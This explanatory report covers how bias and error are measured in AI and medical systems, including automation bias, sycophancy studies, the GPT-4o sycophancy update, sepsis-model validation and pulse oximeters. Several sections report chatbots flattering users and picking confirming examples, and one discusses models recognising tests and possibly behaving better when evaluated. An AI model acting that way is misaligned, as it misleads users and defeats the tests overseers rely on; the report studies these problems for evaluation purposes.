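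| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Cases | Poor response to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 48 | Gave up the right answer in 17 (35%) |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | Did not adopt the right answer in 61 (36%) |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that CORA's answers were right in 87.5% of the cases, so the doctors would have scored higher by accepting all of them. They would then have accepted 100% of the wrong advice. People can therefore score well by blindly accepting answers from a system that is usually right, so assurance also requires the reliance rates.

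Chanda and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each citation supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no support did so in 2 of 25. However, doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. Randomly attaching strong or weak citations to the same wrong answers would show how much the citations themselves influence doctors.

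Published rates of automation bias often use a different denominator, which can make the problem look smaller. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate of about 7% among experts judging whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. The experts gave up a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments. But the 560 include all the assessments where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong, and this error could not have happened in those.

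*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists made an error by adopting a wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). The model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264, so its wrong predictions misled pathologists in at least 10% of the cases where they could have. That is still much better than the result for doctors using CORA, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

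The acceptance rate for wrong advice should be calculated only over decisions where the user was initially correct and the system was wrong, and there are usually few of these. If a system is 95% accurate and its users are right 80% of the time on their own, only about 40 decisions in 1,000 will meet this condition, assuming their errors are independent. With 40 cases, a measured acceptance rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

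Planting errors provides more cases, but it can also change how people behave. Someone who finds errors in half of the recommendations may become more suspicious than a user whose system fails once a month. Testers should plant errors at a realistic rate where practical, and otherwise report the rate they used. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice may also make them think harder or defend that answer, so a second group should see the advice without answering first. Chang and colleagues included both arrangements.

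### What sycophantic answers do to users

Many questions have no correct answer for the user to give up. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend may simply become surer of being in the right. To measure this, researchers can ask people for their views before and after, and compare the change with that in a control group:

effect on belief = (after − before, with the system) − (after − before, control group)

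Suppose people who use the chatbot move from 4.0 to 5.2 on a seven-point scale of how right they feel, while people who only write about their quarrel move from 4.0 to 4.3. The chatbot's effect is 0.9 points, because thinking about the quarrel accounts for the other 0.3. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, they can also compare the final ratings alone, since the groups should start with similar ratings on average.

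*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised experiments. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people who used the first, sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who used the other. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends.

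This comparison doesn't show how much sycophancy adds to what people would have believed anyway. The second chatbot was instructed to disagree, so part of the gap may come from people losing confidence after criticism. A third group with a neutral chatbot, or none, would help separate the two effects.

The other experiment had a more natural comparison. 804 people read about a conflict and imagined themselves as the writer, whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with the writer or agreed with the forum. Those whose reply sided with the writer felt more in the right, by 2.04 points. The forum's verdict is only one standard, but the sycophantic reply moved people away from it. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with a total of 2,405 people and conclude that even one interaction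 can have such effects.

In both of the earlier experiments, users still rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who relied on user ratings would therefore choose the sycophantic version, and training on those ratings would make a model more sycophantic. Asking users whether the chatbot was fair wouldn't solve this, because they described the two versions as objective about equally often. Ratings can reveal faults that users notice, such as slow or confusing answers, but they are a poor way to detect sycophancy because users don't know when it has misled them.

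A chatbot can also strengthen a mistaken belief without flattery or false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) examines what happens when an assistant picks examples that fit the user's theory. Suppose a user trying to work out a hidden rule gives a 10% chance to a narrow rule that allows 10 number sequences. The true rule allows 40, including those 10. The assistant draws three examples from the 10 that fit the narrow rule.

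Each example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/40 under the broad one. A user who takes them for random examples of the true rule should therefore multiply the odds of the narrow rule by four each time:

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9

That raises the user's confidence in the wrong rule from 10% to 88%, even though every example is valid and the reasoning is sound. Three random examples of the true rule would almost certainly have exposed the mistake, because the chance that all three would also fit the narrow rule is only 1 in 64.

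In the paper's experiment, the true rule was "even numbers". Of the participants who received random examples of it, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used GPT with its default behaviour. A grader checking each of GPT's examples against the rule could find no errors, so this distortion shows up only in what users come to believe.

### Whether human review is enough

Many rules and company policies rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes, and some evidence supports this. In the lung pathology trial, accuracy fell with AI assistance in only 0.6% of readings and rose more often. When an AI suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as beginners, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

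Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested them on 72 doctors with training in AI. The doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each case based on the judgements of three other kinds of model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

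However, other models can probably easily detect an error that researchers insert into one model's answer. If all the models share an error, as often happens, the light may be green and the doctor may trust the wrong answer more. A fair test of such warnings would include natural errors that several models make.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports results from real clinics. A program could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which the researchers take as evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted its output. But the notes would also be hard to tell apart if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and this comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

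Kasneci and Kasneci argue that reviewers need expertise, time, access to the evidence, and the authority and organisational protection to overrule the system. They call review without these conditions "fictional human oversight". The evidence for these conditions varies. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, for instance, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

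Even under all these conditions, a reviewer usually sees one case at a time, while a systematic distortion is a pattern across many cases. Pneumonia is a plausible diagnosis for an 82-year-old who can't breathe, so a doctor has little reason to object. The bias becomes obvious only when someone compares the predictions for older and younger patients. Reviewers can more easily catch an error that conflicts with evidence in front of them, such as a summary that contradicts the letter beside it. Human review therefore helps catch some errors, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it alone.

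An organisation can measure how well its own reviewers do. Kasneci and Kasneci note that a high approval rate may mean that the system is good or that nobody is really checking. They suggest tracking review times, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. A hospital could add 20 discharge summaries that each omit a side effect to its doctors' normal workload, with a safeguard to correct each one before it affects a patient. If the doctors caught 6 of the 20, the detection rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 54%. The hospital could conclude that its doctors probably miss about half of such omissions or more.

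## Observation of deployed systems

Outcomes analysis compares a system's outputs with what happened later. A hospital's records, for example, show what happened to thousands of patients, so they can reveal patterns that a reviewer who sees one patient at a time will rarely notice. The method can detect distortions in systems that passed their tests before release, but only if evaluators choose the right outcome.

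### A health-risk algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide who needs one most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used product through the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

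The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year, and its cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. At the median score, the next year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

The researchers then compared the same scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

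The cause was the label, which was the cost of a patient's care. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because the health system spends less on equally ill Black patients, a forecast of cost would understate their illness even if it were more accurate.

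To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made the final decision about enrolment, but they corrected little of the distortion in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

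### Choosing a second outcome

For an outcome Y and a risk score r, the researchers checked whether

average Y at score r in Group 1 = average Y at score r in Group 2

This was roughly true when Y was cost and false when Y was illness. The calculation is easy, but a tester has to think of the second outcome and get the data for it. That outcome should be close to what the system is supposed to serve and come from a different process than the label did. A count of diagnoses doesn't fully meet the second condition, because people who see doctors less often may also get fewer diagnoses. If that happened here, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one. Laboratory results provided a further check that depends less on a doctor's judgement.

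*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a label, because it is well measured and predicts health care use. Cost probably would have passed a check on the whole population, where sicker patients do cost more, but it would have failed a check of whether equally ill Black and White patients cost the same.

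Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models in the same way on different labels, then looked at the 3% of patients to whom each gave the highest scores:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
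| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged the models by how well they found expensive patients would choose the first. The three differ by only a few points in how well they predict each outcome, but the third selects almost twice as many Black patients as the first.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. Changing the label to a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no other change to how the model was built.

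### The Epic sepsis model at other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed it on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

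External validation means testing a system at a site, or on a population, that was not used to develop it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) did this with 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis developed.

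These counts imply that only 843 alerts, about 12%, were correct. Accuracy is a poor way to judge such a model, because the model was correct for about 80% of stays, while a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUCs to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model, whose inputs included antibiotics, could therefore get credit for predicting a case that a doctor had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't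 wrong but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

Epic disputed the study and objected to the low alert threshold, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The objection is partly valid for the number of false alerts, which a higher threshold would reduce. But a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold.

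The model also performed poorly at other sites. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 14.7% of cases within six hours at two county emergency departments, with a median lead time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that performance varied among nine hospitals in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters. A single external validation is therefore not enough to predict how the model will perform at a different hospital.

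### Evaluations of the revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can train it further on their own patients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), it uses Sepsis-3, a consensus definition based on signs of infection and organ failure. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it further on local data. It outperformed the original on every measure at every site.

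Part of the new version's lead may come from the choice of label, because the study evaluated both versions using the sepsis definition that Epic had used to train the new one. But the new version also did better at predicting sepsis before clinicians showed signs of suspecting it.

To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one of the four sites had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

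The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would reduce the share of cases caught from 60% to about 42%.

How testers count the scores matters as well. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the revised model silently, without showing its scores to staff, during 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. They analysed the results per patient, as most studies do, and then per prediction:

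| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

For patients who developed sepsis, the per-patient analysis used the highest score from the eight hours before onset and ignored earlier false alerts. For the others, it used the highest score from the whole stay. Those stays lasted a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, which left little time for a false alert. Both choices make the model look better than it does to a nurse who has to answer each alert.

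Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after one goes off. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC per prediction fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alerts muted later, useful ones. The study, a preprint, used the version without local training. At the four health systems with local training, the AUC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, so the loss is not always so large.

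Before it switches on any alerts, a hospital can borrow from these studies by running the model silently on consecutive patients, choosing its own definition of the outcome, discarding scores that come after staff have acted, and counting alerts as staff would receive them. Good results at a new site still don't rule out shortcuts that work at both the original site and the new one, as with the COVID-19 models that could recognise a patient's sex.

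### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks.

Offline tests, which run a model on stored questions, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic using thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and they did not name sycophancy.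 No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers studying related issues. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version.

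OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test relied on the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to detect a fault that the rating had helped to cause. Similarly, the health-cost algorithm did well when judged by the quantity it had learned to predict.

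The account comes from the company itself and contains no measurement of how sycophantic the update was. It does commit OpenAI to specific changes:

- to add sycophancy tests to the release process
- to let problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good
- to let some volunteers try certain updates before release
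- to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy.

Later figures suggest an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o on an offline sycophancy test and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers to real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI again made these measurements itself, and the relative reductions don't show how common sycophancy still is. In the independent test with forum posts about personal conflicts, GPT-5 still tended to clear posters it had blamed when judging their posts separately.

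### Expert review and samples of real conversations

Expert testers can notice faults that no test covers, but a vague objection is easy to overrule when every metric looks good. One solution is to agree before testing that an objection delays the release until someone has investigated it. Under that rule, a tester's comment that GPT-4o felt wrong could have led OpenAI to ask the model a few hundred questions, each with and without the user's opinion, and to learn within days whether the opinion changed its answers.

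Giving testers this power will sometimes delay a sound update. A company can measure how often this happens by giving the testers some versions with planted faults and some untouched versions.

After release, graders can read a random sample of real conversations, with users' permission where necessary and identifying details removed. If 2% of answers are seriously sycophantic and an update doubles this to 4%, testers would need to grade about 1,140 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two groups. That is a small sample for a service like ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update.

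A single conversation may not show whether the user's opinion influenced the answer, but graders can turn it into a paired-input test by removing the opinion and asking the question again. The test then uses questions people really ask, which may include requests for deeply personal advice. OpenAI admitted that such advice had not been a primary focus before the update.

### Models that recognise a test

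Another weakness of tests written in advance is that a model may recognise them and behave differently. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group.

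The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. This doesn't mean that they do so unprompted, or that they behave better when they do. But a model that did both could pass a sycophancy test and still flatter its users once deployed.

Building the test from real conversations is a promising remedy. Testers take stored conversations, remove personal details, cut each one off just before the assistant's reply and have the new model write that reply. They can then use the measurement that Needham and colleagues used to check whether the model can distinguish the rebuilt conversations from untouched ones. An AUC near 0.5 means it does no better than chance, so it probably isn't reacting to signs of a test.

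However, only the new model's next reply is realistic, because the user's later messages responded to the old model. The method therefore can't show how a long conversation with the new model would develop. Stored conversations also contain few examples of newer uses.

### Drift monitoring

A system can also become distorted after release because its users, inputs or the model itself have changed. Drift monitoring tracks the same figures over time to detect this. Some are available at once, such as the average score, the share of patients over 80 or the number of alerts. Others, such as the share of alerts that turn out to be right, can be calculated only once the outcomes are known.

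Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 sepsis alerts a month, and 20% of past alerts were correct. The monthly share of correct alerts will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. A common rule is to investigate any month in which the share is more than three standard errors from its usual value, which here means below about 16% or above about 24%. Small groups need separate charts with wider limits.

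Monitoring for change can't find a distortion that was there from the start. The health-cost algorithm could have understated Black patients' illness by the same amount every month for years, and its monitoring chart would have stayed flat. The baseline therefore needs its own validation, against an outcome other than the one the developer used.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. If the share of correct alerts falls, the model may have deteriorated, the hospital may be admitting different patients, or doctors may be treating patients earlier. Testers can check whether a language model itself has changed by asking it the same set of questions every week, much as they use anchor items to check an AI grader.

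### Late, missing and altered outcomes

All outcomes analysis has to wait until the outcomes are known. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the following year's costs and health records, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, long before anyone could have measured its effect on users' lives. Signals such as complaints arrive sooner, but they reveal only the faults that users notice.

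Evaluators never observe some outcomes because the system's decisions determine who gets checked. Suppose a program reads 1,000 skin photographs and sends 100 patients for a biopsy, which finds 40 cancers. Nobody examines the other 900 patients, so the hospital knows that 40% of the referrals were right but not how many cancers the program missed. If doctors also examined a random 100 of the 900 and found 2 cancers, they would estimate that the program missed 18 cancers in total and that its sensitivity was 40 / 58, or 69%. With so few cases, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 95%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but it is feasible only if the extra examinations are safe and affordable.

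The sepsis studies have a similar gap. The Sepsis-3 label requires a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study. A model that overlooked the same patients as the doctors would score no worse for it, because here too the labels share the model's error.

A system can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with an alert are about to develop sepsis, and prompt treatment prevents it in 10 of them. Only 20 of the alerts will then appear correct in the records, so the model will look less accurate because its alerts helped patients. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. A false alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, and so appear correct.

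Wong and colleagues checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the hospitals introduced the revised model, and found no significant change. That is reassuring, but the two effects could have cancelled out. The hospitals had also used the original model's alerts before, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without alerts. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise ran checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used.

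Running a model silently avoids the problem, because scores that nobody sees can't affect treatment. Wong and colleagues considered this the ideal design, but their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. Once a system is in use, a hospital could withhold a random share of its alerts and compare those patients with the ones whose alerts were shown, which would also show whether the alerts help patients. Withholding alerts would need ethical approval and becomes harder to justify as staff come to rely on the system, so the best time to collect outcomes that the alerts haven't affected is before they go live.

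## Validation practice in medical laboratories and medical devices

A hospital laboratory can check a measurement by testing the same blood sample again with a better method, without waiting for the patient's outcome. Laboratories have therefore developed direct tests for systematic error, and some of these tests also work for AI systems. Regulators of medical devices have been slower to require such tests. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, met an overall accuracy limit for years while tending to read too high in people with dark skin.

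### Comparing two methods with a Bland-Altman plot

Suppose a laboratory wants to replace its reference method for blood glucose with a faster analyser. It measures five samples both ways, in millimoles per litre:

| Reference method | New analyser | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.1 | +1.1 |
| 6.0 | 6.9 | +0.9 |
| 8.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 |
| 10.0 | 11.1 | +1.1 |
| 12.0 | 12.9 | +0.9 |

The correlation between the two methods is 0.9995, but the analyser reads about 1.0 too high every time. That is enough to push a patient with a fasting glucose of 6.2 over the usual diabetes threshold of 7.0. Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change it. Correlation also rises when the samples cover a wider range, even if the errors stay the same size.

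The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised a plot of the differences instead. Each sample becomes a point, with the difference between the two methods on the vertical axis and their average on the horizontal axis. The laboratory then draws a line at the mean difference and two more at the limits of agreement:

limits of agreement = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

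If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between the limits. Here the mean difference is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.1, so the limits are about 0.8 and 1.2. (A real comparison would need far more than five samples.) The mean difference reflects trueness, and the distance between the limits reflects precision. If the points slope upwards, the error grows with the concentration.

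The same plot works for any AI system that outputs a number, such as a bone age, a tumour volume or an essay mark. Text output has to be converted to a number first. An AI grader that gives every answer 0.8 points more than the experts do would correlate perfectly with them, so a high correlation with human raters doesn't rule out inflated marks. Opposite errors in two groups can still cancel out in the mean difference, but colouring the points by group would reveal them.

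### Interference tests, reference materials and proficiency testing

An interference test checks whether another substance in the blood changes the result. The laboratory divides a sample in two, adds the suspected substance to one half and the same volume of plain solvent to the other, and measures both. High doses of biotin, a vitamin sold for hair and nails, can falsely raise or lower the results of some hormone and heart-attack tests, depending on the test's design.

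This is a paired-input test in which the solvent serves as the control edit. Laboratories usually repeat it at several concentrations to find out how much of the substance a test can tolerate. AI testers could do the same by making a user's stated opinion gradually more insistent. But chemists can list the likely substances from the chemistry of the test and the drugs that patients take, whereas a language model can be given any text. The effect of a substance also usually grows smoothly with the dose, while changing one word in a prompt may flip an answer that a longer edit leaves alone. Passing at two strengths is therefore weaker evidence about the strengths in between for a language model than for a laboratory test.

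A certified reference material is a sample with a published value and uncertainty. A competent body, often a national measurement institute, establishes the value by a more reliable method. Suppose the certified value is 5.00, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. The laboratory's ten measurements of the material average 5.20, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of that average is 0.10 / √10, or 0.032, and the combined uncertainty is √(0.02² + 0.032²), or about 0.037. The observed bias of 0.20 is more than five times the combined uncertainty, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

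For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a certified reference material is a set of cases with unusually reliable labels, such as scans confirmed by biopsy. Both can be unrepresentative, because purifying or freeze-drying a reference material can make it behave differently from fresh blood, and doctors take biopsies mainly from patients they already suspect of having the disease. Unlike a blood analyser, a language model may also have memorised the answers to published test cases during training, so testers have to keep the cases private and replace them from time to time.

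In proficiency testing, an organiser sends portions of the same material to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the assigned value. Each laboratory gets a score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / σ

where σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 calls for action. A laboratory that scores +1.5 in four rounds running passes every time. But if its random scatter matches σ, the average of four scores has a standard error of only 0.5, so an average of +1.5 is strong evidence of bias. Looking at the scores together reveals what each pass conceals.

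A hospital group could send the same cases to every site using a particular AI system. Identical software will usually give the same answer to the same file, so the exercise is informative only if it includes local steps such as scanning, image conversion and the choice of alert threshold. It could then reveal a badly configured site, but it would miss a distortion built into every copy. Laboratory comparisons likewise miss an error shared by all participants when the organiser uses the participants' average as the assigned value.

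### Pulse oximeters and dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin and estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The reference method, analysing blood drawn from an artery, is slower and more painful. According to HealthDay's *Fingertip Blood Oxygen Monitors Are Less Accurate For People Of Color* (2026), a normal reading is usually between 95% and 100%, and one below 90% to 92% calls for medical attention.

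To test a device, manufacturers lower the blood oxygen of healthy volunteers in a laboratory and compare its readings with arterial samples. They summarise the errors in one figure, the accuracy root mean square, or Arms:

Arms = √(average of (oximeter reading − arterial value)²)

The usual limit on a pulse oximeter's root-mean-square error (Arms) is 3 percentage points. Since mean squared error equals bias squared plus variance, a device that reads 2 points high on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, has an Arms of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. It passes, even though its readings for a patient whose true saturation is 88% will average 90%.

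The pooled figure can also hide a much larger error in a small group. Suppose 15% of the readings come from people with dark skin, for whom the device reads 4 points high, and 85% come from people for whom it has no bias. If the standard deviation is 2 points in both groups, Arms is 4.47 for the first group and 2.00 for the second. The pooled figure is √(0.15 × 20 + 0.85 × 4), or 2.53, which is well below the limit.

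Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* cites a commentary in a JAMA journal which notes that problems with pulse oximeters in people with darker skin were first reported nearly 40 years ago. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended, but did not require, that manufacturers include people with a range of skin tones in their tests. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, describes a study of clearance summaries, the documents that the FDA publishes when it allows a device onto the market. Only 25% of the oximeter summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the guidance. Some manufacturers may have run the tests without mentioning them, but a hospital comparing products could not tell this from the summaries.

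Sjoding and colleagues (2020) brought the problem wide attention with *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared oximeter readings with arterial measurements taken within ten minutes, and looked at cases where the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%. At one university hospital, arterial saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of these measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In a second dataset, from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

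A small average bias can produce a gap this large. Suppose that when an unbiased oximeter reads 94%, the true values are centred on 94% with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 2.3% of them will be below 88%. If the device reads 1.5 points too high, the true values are centred on 92.5%, and about 6.7% will be below 88%. A bias of half a standard deviation therefore almost triples the number of dangerous misses.

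Sjoding and colleagues relied on recorded race, a crude substitute for skin colour, and on patients ill enough to need arterial samples. A British study published in January 2026 measured skin tone with an instrument. According to HealthDay, it tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had supplied for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, using more than 11,000 measurements from over 900 intensive-care patients. For patients with darker skin, all five gave higher readings, by up to 1.5 points on average, and missed more cases of low oxygen.

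### The FDA's proposed tests for oximeters

The FDA warned doctors and patients about the problem in 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. In January 2025 it published a draft of new recommendations, the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025). It keeps the overall limit and adds two tests for differences between skin tones:

- Arms must be below 3 points over all participants.
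- The average error must not differ too much between people with light, medium and dark skin, as judged by eye on a ten-level colour chart. The largest difference between any two groups must be below 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%.
- The same two limits apply to the change in average error across a 100-point difference in skin colour, as measured by an instrument where the sensor touches the skin.

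For each test, the manufacturer has to show that the result is statistically reliable, for example by showing that the whole 95% confidence interval is within the limit. The FDA recommends at least 150 healthy participants, with at least a quarter in each skin-tone group, and at least 3,000 pairs of readings. A skin-tone group could therefore have only about 38 people. Each person provides 20 or more readings, but repeated readings from one person tend to err in the same direction, so they provide less information than the same number of readings from different people.

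Manufacturers should also include every enrolled participant in the analysis and report how many pairs of readings are incomplete. Otherwise, a device that often fails to give a reading on dark skin could look better than it is. The FDA recommends Bland-Altman plots as well, with the points coded by skin-tone group.

The new tests would catch the device in the earlier example that reads 4 points high only on dark skin. They wouldn't necessarily catch one that reads 2 points high on everyone, because both tests compare groups with each other. If that device also had a scatter of 2 points in every group, its Arms would be 2.83, and it could pass all three tests in a study large enough to put the whole confidence interval for Arms below 3. The Bland-Altman plot would show the shared bias, but the draft sets no separate limit for it.

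Another weakness is the use of healthy volunteers. The FDA's 2022 panel said that factors such as poor circulation, which is common in intensive care, explain some of the difference in performance. A laboratory study lets researchers cover the full range of oxygen levels, which would be hard with patients, but it may miss errors that appear only when someone is both dark-skinned and very ill.

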